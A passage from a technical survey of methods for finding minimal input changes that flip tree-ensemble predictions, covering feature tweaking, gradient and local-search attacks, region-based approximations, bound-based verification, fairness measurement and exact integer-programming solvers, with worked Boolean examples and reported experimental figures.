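The argument fails because a constraint can make a hard problem easy. For example, 3-SAT becomes trivial if every variable must be true, since only one assignment is left to check. In feature tweaking, the constraint leaves at most one candidate per leaf. Tolomei and Silvestri define the problem as finding the candidate that minimizes the cost function, and their simplest algorithm compares x with each of the m candidates on n features, in time proportional to nm. Creating and checking each candidate takes one run of the ensemble. The restricted problem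 is therefore in P, and it can be NP-hard only if P equals NP.

Both papers also say that the algorithm finds the exact solution. This is true only of the restricted problem, where the algorithm checks every candidate. The hardness result applies to the general minimum change problem, in which any input may be the answer. The 2017 paper starts from this general problem, with a minimum over all possible changes, and on the next page narrows it to the candidate set.

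### What a single path can reach

When the trees decide by majority vote and the features are Boolean, the method always finds an input that flips the output if changing one feature is enough. If that change turns the output from no to yes, at least one tree must switch its vote from no to yes. The path this tree follows after the change differs from x only in the changed feature, so the method tries that change.

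This guarantee does not extend to flips that need two changes. For example, suppose three trees vote yes when a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1 respectively, and the input is 000. Each yes-path changes one feature and wins one vote, so every candidate gets only one yes-vote out of three and the method returns nothing. Changing both a and b would flip the output. The method fails here even though this is one of the easy ensembles, in which the trees share no features.

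If the third tree votes yes on "a and b and c" instead, the method finds a flipping input, but not the closest one.

| Path | Candidate | Yes-votes | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 100 | 1 | no |
| b = 1 | 010 | 1 | no |
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 | 111 | 3 | yes |

The method returns 111, with three changes, although 110 already has the votes of the first two trees. The gap can be arbitrarily large. If the third tree requires 98 further features in place of c, the method changes 100 features when two are enough.

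An extra step would fix this last example. After finding an input that flips the output, a program can undo the changes one at a time and keep each reversal that leaves the output flipped. From 111, it can set c back to 0 but then cannot reset a or b, so it ends at 110. This takes at most one extra run of the ensemble per changed feature, but it does not guarantee the smallest change, and it does not help when no candidate flips the output.

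Tree depth also limits the method, because a candidate changes at most as many features as its path tests. If flipping the output requires changing four features, the method cannot find an input that does so in an ensemble of depth 3, no matter how many trees there are.

For example, in the clause trees that encode 3-SAT, each yes-path of a false clause's tree requires changing exactly one variable. Each candidate that feature tweaking tries therefore changes one variable in a false clause, and the method checks whether this makes the whole formula true. If two clauses that share no variable are both false for the starting input, no candidate can make both true.

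The 2017 version can also miss an input that changes the output, because it skips trees that already vote yes. Suppose Tree 1 votes yes when a and b are equal, Tree 2 when a is 1, and Tree 3 when b is 1. On input 00, only Tree 1 votes yes, so the output is no. The yes-paths of Trees 2 and 3 lead to 10 and 01, which get one yes vote each. Tree 1 has a second yes-path, a = 1 and b = 1, which leads to 11 and gets all three votes, but the 2017 version never tries it. The 2019 and 2024 versions try the yes-paths of every tree and would find it.

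When the trees' contributions are added in a weighted sum, the method can miss an input that flips the output with only one change. Suppose one tree contributes −1 when a is 0 and −0.2 when a is 1, and a second tree always adds 0.5. Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the total from −0.5 to 0.3 and flips the output, but the method has no path to try in the first tree because neither of its leaves is positive. A program could instead try every leaf that raises the tree's contribution. Tolomei and Silvestri limited their 2019 version to trees with equal votes and left gradient-boosted trees to future work.

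Because of these gaps, a failed search does not prove that no suitable input exists. For example, if feature tweaking finds no way to change a spam filter's output for an email, small edits to that email might still change it.

### The advertising experiment

Tolomei and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on 1,500 ads from Yahoo Gemini, an advertising network. They counted an ad as high-quality if people stayed on the page it led to for more than about 62.5 seconds on average. The features described the ad and its page, for example the number of images, the length of the text and the number of links. The random forest was more accurate than boosted trees and a single tree, so they used it for the recommendations. The method didn't change features that recorded past visits, which an advertiser can't alter.

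The share of low-quality ads for which the method found any recommendation depended on ε.

| ε, in standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads with a recommendation | 58.5% | 64.2% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 63.2% |

These figures also show that the method misses flipping inputs on a trained forest. With ε at 0.5, it found one for 77.4% of the ads, so at least 18.9% of the ads had a flipping input that it missed with ε at 0.01. The experiment did not include an exact solver, so the number of flipping inputs missed among the remaining 22.6% of ads is unknown.

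A larger ε probably helps because one step crosses the thresholds of several trees. Suppose Tree 1 votes yes if income is above 40 and debt is at most 9, Tree 2 votes yes if income is above 42 and debt is at most 10, and Tree 3 always votes no. The applicant has an income of 38 and a debt of 12. With ε = 0.5, the path of Tree 1 leads to an income of 40.5, too low for Tree 2, and the path of Tree 2 leads to a debt of 9.5, too high for Tree 1. With ε = 2.5, the path of Tree 1 leads to an income of 42.5 and a debt of 6.5, which satisfies both trees. If a tree requires a value within a narrow range, a large step can overshoot it, which may explain the drop at ε = 1. Boolean features have no step size to choose, since changing a bit changes it for every tree.

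Yahoo staff who advise advertisers then rated the recommendations for 100 low-quality ads. Two people judged each recommendation, and a third decided when they disagreed. They rated 57.3% of the recommendations as helpful, 42.3% as not helpful, and 0.4% as impossible to carry out. About a quarter of the unhelpful ones would have done no harm. The first two raters agreed in only 60.4% of cases. The 2017 paper gives ε as 0.05 for this assessment, while the 2019 paper reports the same percentages with ε at 0.5.

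The ratings measure whether experts found the advice sensible, not whether the method found the smallest change. Tolomei and colleagues also did not test whether visitors stayed longer after an advertiser followed the advice. They point out that the forest misclassifies some ads, so a change can move an ad into the high-quality class without making it better.

The 2019 paper added a medical example and an attack. For 25 patients whom a forest should classify as diabetic, the changes mostly lowered blood glucose, body mass index, skin thickness and blood pressure. For spam, the changes mostly reduced signs such as exclamation marks and long runs of capital letters, but also added semicolons. Tolomei and Silvestri suggest that semicolons are more common in formal messages. A spammer could easily add semicolons to a message that would still be spam.

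### Comparison with a gradient search

Lucic, Haned and colleagues (2020), in *FOCUS*, compared feature tweaking with a method that can change features for many trees at once. FOCUS replaces each test in the ensemble with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. The approximate output then changes gradually with the input, so the program can use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all features a little in the direction that improves the result. The program still uses the original ensemble to check whether the output has flipped.

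The comparison covered 36 settings, combining four datasets, three kinds of model and three distance measures. The table shows the number of settings in which each method produced significantly closer flipping inputs on average.

| Model | FOCUS closer | No significant difference | Feature tweaking closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Random forest | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Boosted trees | 10 | 2 | 0 |
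| All | 20 | 8 | 8 |

Feature tweaking did best on single trees, where it is the leaf-by-leaf search and is exact apart from ε. FOCUS found closer inputs on a single tree in three settings, all of which used cosine distance. This distance measures the angle between two inputs, and moving each feature just past its threshold does not minimise that angle.

FOCUS found a flipping input for every test input in all 36 settings. Feature tweaking failed to find one for some test inputs in six settings, all involving two of the boosted models. Lucic and colleagues also describe a boosted ensemble of three trees in which all three of feature tweaking's candidates fail, much like the trees that vote on a, b and c alone.

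The choice of distance strongly affects the score. FOCUS did better in eleven of the twelve settings with cosine distance. With the sum of absolute changes, each method did better in three settings, and the other six showed no significant difference. On Boolean features, this sum is the number of changed features, so it is the closest of the three distances to the minimum change problem. But Lucic and colleagues removed all categorical features and scaled the rest to between 0 and 1, so their experiment gives little evidence of how either method would do on Boolean features.

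FOCUS is not guaranteed to find the closest input that flips the output either, because gradient descent can stop at a point that no small step improves, even if a much better one lies elsewhere. Lucic and colleagues chose the settings for FOCUS so that it found an answer for every test input and kept the average distance small, while for feature tweaking they chose among four values of ε. Their comparison shows which method came closer under those conditions, but not how much either exceeded the minimum distance.

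### Forests trained to offer recourse

Some models leave people with no practical way to change a decision. Kanamori and colleagues therefore changed how trees learn, so that more people have recourse, meaning a change they can manage that leads to the wanted output. When the program chooses a test for a tree, it considers both the classification errors and the share of training examples that cannot reach a leaf with the wanted output with acceptable effort. Kanamori and colleagues used feature tweaking after training to measure how much recourse the finished models gave, because it is fast and can handle extra conditions on the changes. The training itself needs no search for flipping inputs.

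For random forests, the program applies the penalty to each tree separately. As with a search along single paths, a person may have a small enough change for every tree and still be unable to make them all at once. In the three-tree example, Trees 2 and 3 need opposite values of c. However, this study's measure of a change's size makes separate changes easier to combine, because it ranks each feature's values across the population and counts only the largest shift in rank. Changing a second feature by no more than the first therefore adds nothing to the measured size.

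In experiments with forests of 200 trees, the average cost of the changes that feature tweaking found fell on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Forest trained for recourse |
|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit) | 0.447 | 0.283 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.298 | 0.232 |
| Credit (card default) | 0.293 | 0.166 |
| Bail (reoffending) | 0.763 | 0.419 |

A value of 0.283 means that the largest shift moves a person past 28.3% of the population on that feature. Since feature tweaking can miss smaller changes, these averages may be too high for both kinds of forest, and the share of people with recourse through a small enough change may be too low. Kanamori and colleagues checked whether the forests trained for recourse did better only because feature tweaking could search them more easily. They used an exact method on 50 test inputs per round of cross-validation, with a limit of 60 seconds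 for each input. With these forests, more people again had recourse, and the changes were smaller.

### One-hot features

Changing an input to follow a path can produce values that no person could have. One-hot encoding, for example, gives each category its own bit, and exactly one of these bits must be 1. A path may test only one of them, and feature tweaking then changes only that bit, which leaves either none or two of the bits equal to 1.

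The COMPAS data in the 2024 experiments contain an example. One bit marks a felony charge and another a misdemeanour charge, and the paper lists both as free to change, with no condition linking them. Someone charged with a felony has bits 1 and 0. A path that requires the felony bit to be 0 changes these to 0 and 0, a person with no charge, and a path that requires the misdemeanour bit to be 1 changes them to 1 and 1. Running the ensemble does not expose the error, because the trees produce an output for any combination of bits. Kanamori and colleagues report no such case, but the algorithm as they describe it does not prevent one. The original experiment on ads also used one-hot encoding.

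An edit like this also changes one bit instead of two, which understates the size of the change, so the method may select an impossible input over a valid one.

If the path sets a category's bit to 1, the program only has to set the other bits of that feature to 0. If the path only rules out the present category, the program has to choose a new one. The remaining categories may all satisfy the path but lead to different votes in other trees. A feature with four categories leaves three choices if the path excludes only the present one, so five such features give 3^5 = 243 combinations. Trying them all keeps the search complete for that path, but there can then be more than one candidate per leaf. Trying only one combination keeps the search fast but can miss some flipping inputs that the path could have reached.

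Bits that encode thresholds on a number may also need repair to satisfy the ordering constraints. Working with the number itself avoids this problem, since the results of all threshold tests on a single value are always consistent.

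## Methods that combine paths from several trees

Feature tweaking fails when no single path changes enough votes. Exhaustive path matching avoids this by checking every leaf tuple, but a large ensemble has too many to check. The methods below also work with leaf tuples but examine only some. Some look for a flipping input close to x. Others compute a bound on the total that any leaf tuple could reach, which can prove that no flipping input exists.

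These methods all use the region of a leaf tuple, which is the set of inputs that follow the paths to all of its leaves. If the features are numerical, the region is a box with one interval per feature. As with a single path, the closest input to x in a region differs from x only in the values that the region rules out.

### Changing one leaf at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, introduced a local search called the leaf-tuple attack. It starts from an input that flips the output and moves towards x by replacing the leaf of one tree at a time.

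1. Find the input in the current region that is closest to x.
2. List the trees whose paths keep this input from being any closer.
3. For each of these trees, drop its path and follow every branch of the tree that the other trees' paths allow. Each new leaf reached this way gives a feasible tuple.
4. Among the tuples that still flip the output, choose the one whose region is closest to x.
5. Repeat until no such tuple is closer than the current one.

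In each tree, step 3 finds at most 2^min(k, h) − 1 new leaves, where h is the tree's depth and k is the number of its thresholds inside the region that the other trees leave open. With hundreds of trees, this region is small, so k is usually small. The program computes the output of a new tuple by subtracting the old leaf's value from the total and adding the new one's. On a boosted model for MNIST handwritten digits, with 400 trees for the two classes being compared, the search took about 159 steps and examined about 368 tuples per step.

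Shared features can block these steps. In the three-tree example, suppose x is 0000 and the search starts from 1111, four changes away. Replacing only Tree 1's leaf leads to 0111, and replacing only Tree 3's leaf leads to 1110, but the output for both is no. Tree 2's leaf cannot change alone, because Tree 3's leaf also requires c = 1. The search would stop at 1111, although 1100 is only two changes from x.

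Zhang and colleagues therefore let one step change several trees if they all use the same threshold. Changing c from 1 to 0 then moves both Tree 2 and Tree 3 to new leaves. The new region has a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and any value of d, so its closest input to x is 1100. This exception is essential for Boolean features, because all tests of a Boolean feature use the same threshold.

When the search stops, no tuple one leaf away is closer to x and still flips the output. Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, that no feasible combination of the leaves in the closer tuples one leaf away is both closer to x and flips the output. If replacing five leaves together still flipped the output, for example, then replacing only the one that moves the total least toward the original output would also flip it, and the search would have taken that step.

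The closest flipping input may need a leaf outside this set. Suppose an ensemble has four one-test trees and a constant, and its total is

3a + b + c + d − 2.5.

From 0111, the search cannot set any of b, c or d to 0 without losing the yes output, and setting a to 1 moves further from 0000. It therefore stops three changes from 0000, although 1000 also gives a yes and is only one change away. With more features like b, c and d, and a correspondingly larger weight on a, the gap between these two distances can grow without limit.

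To make such failures less likely, Zhang and colleagues run the search from 20 random flipping inputs and keep the best result. They find each one by adding random noise to x until the output changes.

The 2020 experiments compared the attack with an exact solver based on integer programming. The table gives average results on boosted models with features scaled to between 0 and 1. Distance is the sum of the changes.

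| Dataset | Trees | Distance, leaf-tuple attack | Distance, exact solver | Time, leaf-tuple attack | Time, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.002 s | 0.012 s |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 160 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.039 s | 314 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.049 s | 25 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 400 | 0.341 | 0.207 | 0.267 s | 57 s |

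On MNIST, the inputs the attack found were on average 65% further from the original than the optimum. When distance was measured as the largest change to any single feature, they were about twice as far away as the optimum. The attack did better on random forests. With Euclidean distance, the average distance was at most 7% above the optimum on all nine datasets and matched it to the reported precision on six.

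Larger steps would find closer answers but take more computation. On HIGGS, the attack's answer and the optimum differed in 23 of the 300 trees in the median case, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that reaching the optimum would have taken steps that change eight trees at once. They also tried a version that can move to any leaf of any tree and then reruns the ensemble. On MNIST, this version reduced the average Euclidean distance from 0.108 to 0.081 but took more than 20 times as long.

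### Greedy changes to single features

Kantchelian and colleagues' approximate method starts from x and repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the sum of the trees' outputs furthest towards the wanted output, until the ensemble's output flips. It is designed to change few features and does not account for how far each one moves.

Choosing a change by running the whole ensemble on every candidate is slow. With numerical features, there is roughly one candidate per threshold in the model. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4, with 15 tests each, has up to 15,000 candidates, and running the ensemble on all of them takes up to 60 million tests.

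Symbolic prediction finds the best single-feature change without these repeated runs. It goes down each tree once, following both branches at a node where possible, and records which features would have to change. It abandons a branch as soon as that branch requires changing two features. At each leaf reached with one change, it records the feature, the interval allowed for its new value, and the difference from the tree's current output. It then adds up these differences over all trees to find the change that raises the total most.

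For an ensemble with N nodes, this takes on the order of N log N steps, or about 200,000 in the example. The saving over running every tree on every candidate is roughly a factor of the number of trees, although Kantchelian and colleagues call it an exponential improvement. The saving is even smaller when there are few Boolean features, since each allows only one change. With 100 such features, running the 1,000 trees on every candidate takes only about 400,000 tests.

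In the three-tree example at 0000, changing b is the only single change that wins a vote, Tree 2's, so the method sets b to 1. Setting a to 1 then wins Tree 1's vote, and the method reaches 1100, the closest flipping input.

The greedy choice fails when a change is useful only in combination with others. Suppose one tree adds 3 if a, b and c are all 1, another adds 1 if d is 1 and a, b and c are all 0, and a constant subtracts 2. From 0000, the method sets d to 1, which raises the total from −2 to −1. Every further change lowers the total to −2, and the best next step is then to undo that change, so the algorithm as written never stops. If it were forbidden to undo changes, it would end at 1111 after four changes, although the three changes that lead to 1110 would be enough.

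The leaf-tuple attack starts from an input that already flips the output, and it can change several features of one path in a single step. Zhang and colleagues tested how much these larger steps matter by limiting their search to one feature at a time. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance rose from 0.108 to 0.229, while the time fell only from 0.105 to 0.069 seconds. The limited search also started from flipping inputs, so these figures do not measure the greedy method.

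The greedy method was fast enough to use during training. In each of 1,000 boosting rounds, Kantchelian and colleagues used symbolic prediction to create a new altered copy of each of 11,876 training images. They trained the model to classify these copies, more than 11 million in total, correctly.

### Searching only regions that contain data

The search can also be limited to live regions, which contain at least one example from the training, validation or test data. *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) introduces LIRE, a method that runs every example through the forest once and stores the example's region and the forest's output. For a new input x, LIRE computes the distance from x to each stored region with the wanted output and returns the point in the nearest region that is closest to x.

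With N examples there are at most N live regions, however many trees the forest has. Searching M of them over n features takes on the order of M × n steps, because the distance to a box can be computed one feature at a time. In contrast, the number of feasible leaf tuples passed a million with only a few trees in the paper's experiments on small datasets. LIRE took about 0.2 seconds per input to search 55,000 regions for an MNIST forest with 100 trees and about 9,400 leaves per tree. On another dataset, with 1,000 trees and 2,400 features, it took 1.3 seconds.

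LIRE returns an answer whenever the forest gives the wanted output to at least one stored example. That answer is never further from x than the nearest such example, because the example lies in a region LIRE searches. In the three-tree example, let x be 0000 and suppose that 1101 is the only stored example with output yes. Its region allows either value of d, so LIRE returns 1100, which is one change closer to x than 1101.

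If the only stored yes-example is 1111, its region contains no other input. LIRE then returns 1111, four changes away, and misses 1100 because no stored example lies in the region containing 1100.

Boolean features make this problem worse. In a large forest, the paths that an example follows usually test nearly every feature together, so its region contains little more than the example itself. LIRE then does hardly better than picking the nearest example with the wanted output. With numerical features, the result can move away from the example until it reaches a threshold.

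Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada describe the approximation as quite good on small forests but worse as the number of trees grows. In their tests with 100 trees, LIRE's answers were on average about twice as far from the original input as an exact solver's on two small datasets. On Spambase, a collection of emails with 57 features, they were about 11 times as far in Euclidean distance. Feature tweaking also found closer answers than LIRE on Spambase, but it found no valid answer for any of the ten MNIST inputs tested.

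The 2020 comparison by Zhang and colleagues included an earlier attack by Yang and co-authors, which also searches only regions containing training examples. On the boosted MNIST model, its changes to an input summed to 46.5 on average, compared with 0.341 for the leaf-tuple attack and 0.207 for the exact solver. A gap remained even on HIGGS, which has 10.5 million training examples, where the attack averaged 0.611 and the optimum was 0.013.

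Whether such distances are a problem depends on the purpose. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada argue that answers near real data are more likely to be realistic, which matters to someone who wants an explanation. A much closer input that flips the prediction may differ by a few pixels and still look like the same digit. But a security engineer who used LIRE's distance to measure the model's robustness could overestimate that robustness by a factor of a hundred or more.

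### Adding up best cases

These searches, like feature tweaking, cannot prove that no flipping input exists. A proof has to cover every tuple, which an upper bound on the total can do without listing them.

The simplest bound is the sum of the highest leaf value still reachable in each tree. No allowed input can score higher, since each input reaches only one leaf per tree. If the sum is not above zero, no allowed input gets a yes.

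Suppose at most one feature may change in the three-tree example at 0000, where a yes-vote counts as +1 and a no-vote as −1. Reaching a yes-leaf in Tree 1 or Tree 3 takes two changes, so only Tree 2 can vote yes. The trees' highest possible votes add up to −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which proves that no single change flips the output.

The same bound fails to show that holding a at 0 fixes the output. Tree 1 must then vote no, but Trees 2 and 3 can each vote yes, so the bound is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. No input reaches this sum, because Trees 2 and 3 need opposite values of c to vote yes.

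Merging trees before adding up their best cases removes such conflicts. Trees 2 and 3 together can contribute at most 0, since one of them always votes no. The bound becomes −1 + 0 = −1, which proves that a = 0 fixes the output. The choice of which trees to merge matters, because merging Trees 1 and 2 instead leaves the bound at 1.

A 2019 verification method by Chen and co-authors combines matching leaves within groups of trees, then adds the best value from each group. Each combination is a clique in the graph of matching paths. For 100 trees with 16 leaves each, merging in pairs gives at most 50 × 256 = 12,800 combined leaves, and merging in fours gives at most about 1.6 million. Merging all the trees would give an exact answer but would require exhaustive path matching.

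A positive bound can therefore mean either that a flipping input exists or that the groups' best cases conflict. The method does not show which, because it does not build an input that reaches the bound. By repeating the check for different distances, a program can find a distance within which no flipping input exists, which is a lower bound on the distance to the closest one.

How close the lower bound is to the true distance depends heavily on how distance is measured. The table shows averages that Zhang and colleagues reported for boosted models. They used the method of Chen and co-authors when distance was the largest single change, and a later extension by Wang and co-authors when it was the sum of changes.

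| Dataset | Lower bound, largest change | Exact, largest change | Lower bound, sum of changes | Exact, sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.367 | 0.372 |
| Covtype | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.052 |
| HIGGS | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| MNIST | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.207 |

A limit on the largest change lets each feature change independently of the others. All features share a limit on the sum of the changes, but each group's best case may use all of it. For example, suppose one tree votes yes when a = 1, another when b = 1 and a third when c = 1. The input is a = b = c = 0, and only one feature may change. Each tree can vote yes when considered separately, so the best cases add up to 3, but changing one feature gives only one yes vote.

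On Boolean features the largest change is always 1, so only the weaker kind of bound, on the sum of the changes, is useful. On MNIST that bound was only 6% of the true distance and barely higher than the bound on the largest change, which is always a lower bound on the sum as well.

Running a local search alongside such a bound gives a range for the true distance. For the largest change on MNIST, computing both the lower bound of 0.011 and the leaf-tuple attack's upper bound of 0.029 took less than ten seconds per input. The exact solver took about six minutes to find the true value, 0.014.

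### Refining an inconclusive bound

Splitting the input space can also settle an inconclusive case. In the example with a held at 0, the inputs can be split into those with c = 0 and those with c = 1. Tree 3 must vote no when c = 0, and Tree 2 must vote no when c = 1, so the trees' best cases add up to −1 in each half.

*Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) combines splitting the input space with a logic solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions. The method first removes branches that the question rules out, such as a branch for people under 23 when the question is about men aged 32 or older. If the solver runs out of time, the method divides the input space at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable and tries each part separately. A user who stops it early still learns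 which parts contain an answer, which contain none and which are still undecided.

In 2021 the same researchers published Veritas, which refines a bound by choosing leaves one tree at a time. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) describe the search in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*. A partial tuple contains one leaf from each tree processed so far. Its score is the sum of those leaf values plus the highest value that each remaining tree can still reach. Veritas takes the partial tuple with the highest score, picks one of its remaining trees, and makes a new partial tuple for each leaf of that tree that is compatible with the paths already chosen.

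With a held at 0, the first score in the example is 1. Veritas could next choose a leaf for Tree 2.

| Leaf of Tree 2 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Best case for Tree 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| b = 1, c = 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| b = 1, c = 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

No score is above zero, so no yes-input has a = 0. Veritas has proved this without choosing a leaf for Tree 3.

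A tuple's score is never lower than the total of any complete tuple that can grow from it. So if the tuple with the highest score is complete, its total is the maximum, and any input in its region reaches it. Given enough time and memory, the search either finds a flipping input or proves that there is none. If it stops early, the highest remaining score is still an upper bound on the maximum, but the result is inconclusive if that score is above zero and the search has found no flipping input. To find complete tuples sooner, Veritas can also choose among partial tuples whose scores are within a small amount ε of the highest. The first solution is then at most ε below the maximum.

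### Several classes

With more than two classes, a user may want to know whether changing the input can produce one particular class. Earlier verification methods compare that class with each of the others in turn. If one of the others always scores at least as high, no change can produce the wanted class. But if the wanted class can outscore each of the others separately, it may do so on different inputs, so the comparisons don't show that any single input produces it.

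Devos and colleagues give an example with three trees that test age, height and body mass index. Class 0 outscores class 1 only for people under 40 with a height below 200, and outscores class 2 only for people with a height of at least 200. No one meets both conditions, so the forest never outputs class 0, even though class 0 can outscore each of the other classes separately. After small changes to the leaf values, some people do get class 0, but the separate comparisons can still return the same answers.

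A 2024 extension of Veritas compares all classes at once. For each partial tuple, it computes the highest total the wanted class could still get and the lowest total each rival could still get, then subtracts the largest of these rival totals from the wanted class's total. If the result is not above zero, the wanted class cannot win. This bound may overestimate the wanted class's lead, because a tree's highest value for the wanted class and its lowest value for the rival can come from different leaves.

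On six public datasets, separate comparisons left 7% to 30% of the questions unresolved for boosted models and 9% to 27% for random forests. Devos and colleagues call these results incorrect but list them as inconclusive in their table. This problem arises only when searching for a particular class. If any other class will do, comparing the current class with each other class separately is enough, because the output changes if any one of them scores higher.

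For boosted models, the new method was slower than separate comparisons of two classes, because these models have a separate set of trees for each class and each comparison needs only two of the sets. On MNIST, the average time per question rose from less than 0.01 to 0.84 seconds. For random forests, the new method was often at least as fast as the separate comparisons. The models were small, with 5 to 40 trees per forest or per class, because Devos and colleagues chose settings that avoided timeouts.

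### Measuring fairness with pairs of leaf tuples

Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measure the share of inputs whose output stays the same whatever value the protected attribute takes. This shows how often the attribute can change the output, not just whether it ever can. Their method, BoxQTE, can also allow small changes to other numerical attributes and ignore inputs on which the model's confidence is low.

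BoxQTE uses a logic solver to find pairs of leaf tuples with different outputs, where a permitted change can turn an input in the first tuple's region into an input in the second's. It then uses the two regions to compute exactly which inputs in the first can be changed this way. After finding all the partners of a region, it takes the union of these sets, so that it counts no input twice, and adds the union's size to the unfair total.

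The method gives lower and upper bounds while it runs. Let X be the size of the whole input space, L the size of the regions found so far with low confidence, E the size of the other regions fully examined, and U the size of their unfair part. The fair share then satisfies

(E − U) / (X − L) ≤ fair share ≤ (X − L − U) / (X − L).

The lower bound treats everything not yet examined as unfair, and the upper bound treats it as fair.

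Suppose c is the protected feature in the three-tree example, with no other changes allowed and no confidence limit. Changing c never changes the output when a = 0, so those eight inputs are fair. The region containing only 1110 is unfair, because changing c gives 1100, which has a different output. After examining these nine inputs, BoxQTE would report that the share of fair inputs is between 8/16 and 15/16. The only other unfair input is 1100, so the final value is 14/16, or 87.5%.

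In the 2025 experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five datasets common in fairness research. Such a model can have up to 8^50 leaf tuples, about 10^45, though many are not feasible. BoxQTE computed the exact share in all 25 settings without a confidence limit, in 131 seconds on average. The best competing method, which repeatedly splits the input space and checks each part for unfair inputs, finished nine of them within ten minutes. For a model of bank customers, 91.8% of inputs kept their output when only age changed.

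These shares give every possible input the same weight, although many combinations of attribute values may describe nobody, so they do not measure the share of actual customers the model treats unfairly. A model could be fair on close to 100% of possible inputs and still treat many people unfairly if most people's attribute values match the unfair inputs.

The number of pairs to check can grow exponentially with the number of trees. BoxQTE took up to 557 of the 600 seconds allowed for a model of law students, with tolerance for small changes in other attributes. Zhao and colleagues name larger ensembles as the main remaining problem.

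## Experiments with exact solvers on trained ensembles

An exact solver returns a closest flipping input with a proof that none is closer, or proves that no flipping input exists. The minimum change problem is NP-complete, but trained ensembles may be easier than those constructed in the hardness proofs. Since 2016, researchers have tested this by encoding the problem for general-purpose solvers and timing them on trained ensembles.

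### The integer program

An integer program minimizes a linear function of variables subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. The program that Kantchelian and colleagues published in 2016 has a 0/1 variable for each distinct test in the ensemble and another variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the new input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.

In the three-tree example, the test variables are the features a, b, c and d themselves, and there are nine leaf variables.

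| Tree | Leaf variables | Consistency constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | l1: a = 0; l2: a = 1, b = 0; l3: a = 1, b = 1 (yes) | l1 + l2 + l3 = 1; a = l2 + l3; l3 ≤ b ≤ 1 − l2 |
| 2 | m1: b = 0; m2: b = 1, c = 0 (yes); m3: b = 1, c = 1 | m1 + m2 + m3 = 1; b = m2 + m3; m3 ≤ c ≤ 1 − m2 |
| 3 | r1: c = 0; r2: c = 1, d = 0; r3: c = 1, d = 1 (yes) | r1 + r2 + r3 = 1; c = r2 + r3; r3 ≤ d ≤ 1 − r2 |

Every input passes through the root of each tree, so the root's test variable equals the sum of the leaf variables on its 1-side. Lower tests have inequalities instead, because an input may not reach them. For example, if a is 0, then l2 and l3 are both 0, and Tree 1's constraints only limit b to between 0 and 1.

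The output constraint demands two yes-votes:

l3 + m2 + r3 ≥ 2.

The objective is to minimize the Hamming distance, which is the number of features that differ from the starting input. For the starting input 0000, this distance is a + b + c + d. A feature that starts at 1 would contribute 1 minus its variable instead. The solution is the input 1100 (a = b = 1 and c = d = 0), at distance 2, with l3, m2 and r1 equal to 1.

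For a weighted sum, the output constraint multiplies each leaf variable by the value of its leaf. Numerical features need the ordering constraints on their thresholds, and the objective adds 1 for each feature that leaves its original interval. Each categorical feature needs an equation that makes exactly one of its bits 1, so the solver cannot return descriptions of people who could not exist, as feature tweaking sometimes does. The size of the program grows linearly with the size of the ensemble.

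To solve it, a solver first drops the requirement that variables be whole numbers. The resulting linear program is easy to solve, and its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. In the three-tree example, this step already gives the answer. The constraints m2 ≤ 1 − c and r3 ≤ c limit Trees 2 and 3 to one yes-vote between them, even with fractional variables. Tree 1 must therefore supply a full vote, which forces a = b = 1. Adding up each tree's best case would have missed that Trees 2 and 3 need opposite values of c to vote yes.

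On other ensembles, the linear program does not detect the conflict because it allows fractional values. For example, the eight trees built from all eight clauses on p, q and r output no on every input. But if p, q and r are all ½, each tree can divide its weight between two leaves worth +1 and avoid the leaf worth −8, so the linear program reports a total of 8. The solver then has to branch, which means fixing a variable at 0 and at 1 and solving each case separately. Fixing p alone is not enough, but once q is also fixed, the best total in each of the four cases is −1, which proves that the output is always no. The time a solver needs on a trained model depends largely on how many such cases it has to examine.

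### Handwritten digits and a hardened model

Kantchelian and colleagues ran the program on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s in the MNIST dataset. Each image has 784 greyscale pixels, which are the features. They picked 100 test images that every model in their comparison classified correctly. Their boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4 and misclassified 0.25% of the test images.

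That model has up to 16^1,000 leaf tuples, or about 10^1,204. Gurobi, a commercial solver for integer programs, nevertheless found a closest flipping input for all 100 images. It also succeeded on a random forest of 80 trees with depths of up to 22. Kantchelian and colleagues call the running times acceptable but give no figures. The tree ensembles were easier to fool than linear models, a neural network and a support vector machine of similar or lower accuracy.

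Kantchelian and colleagues also ran the solver on a hardened boosted model, which they had trained on images altered by their greedy method. They call this technique adversarial boosting. They limited each alteration to 28 pixels, too few to make a 2 look like a 6. The hardened model misclassified only 0.20% of the test images, but the exact solver was still examining new cases after a day on a six-core machine.

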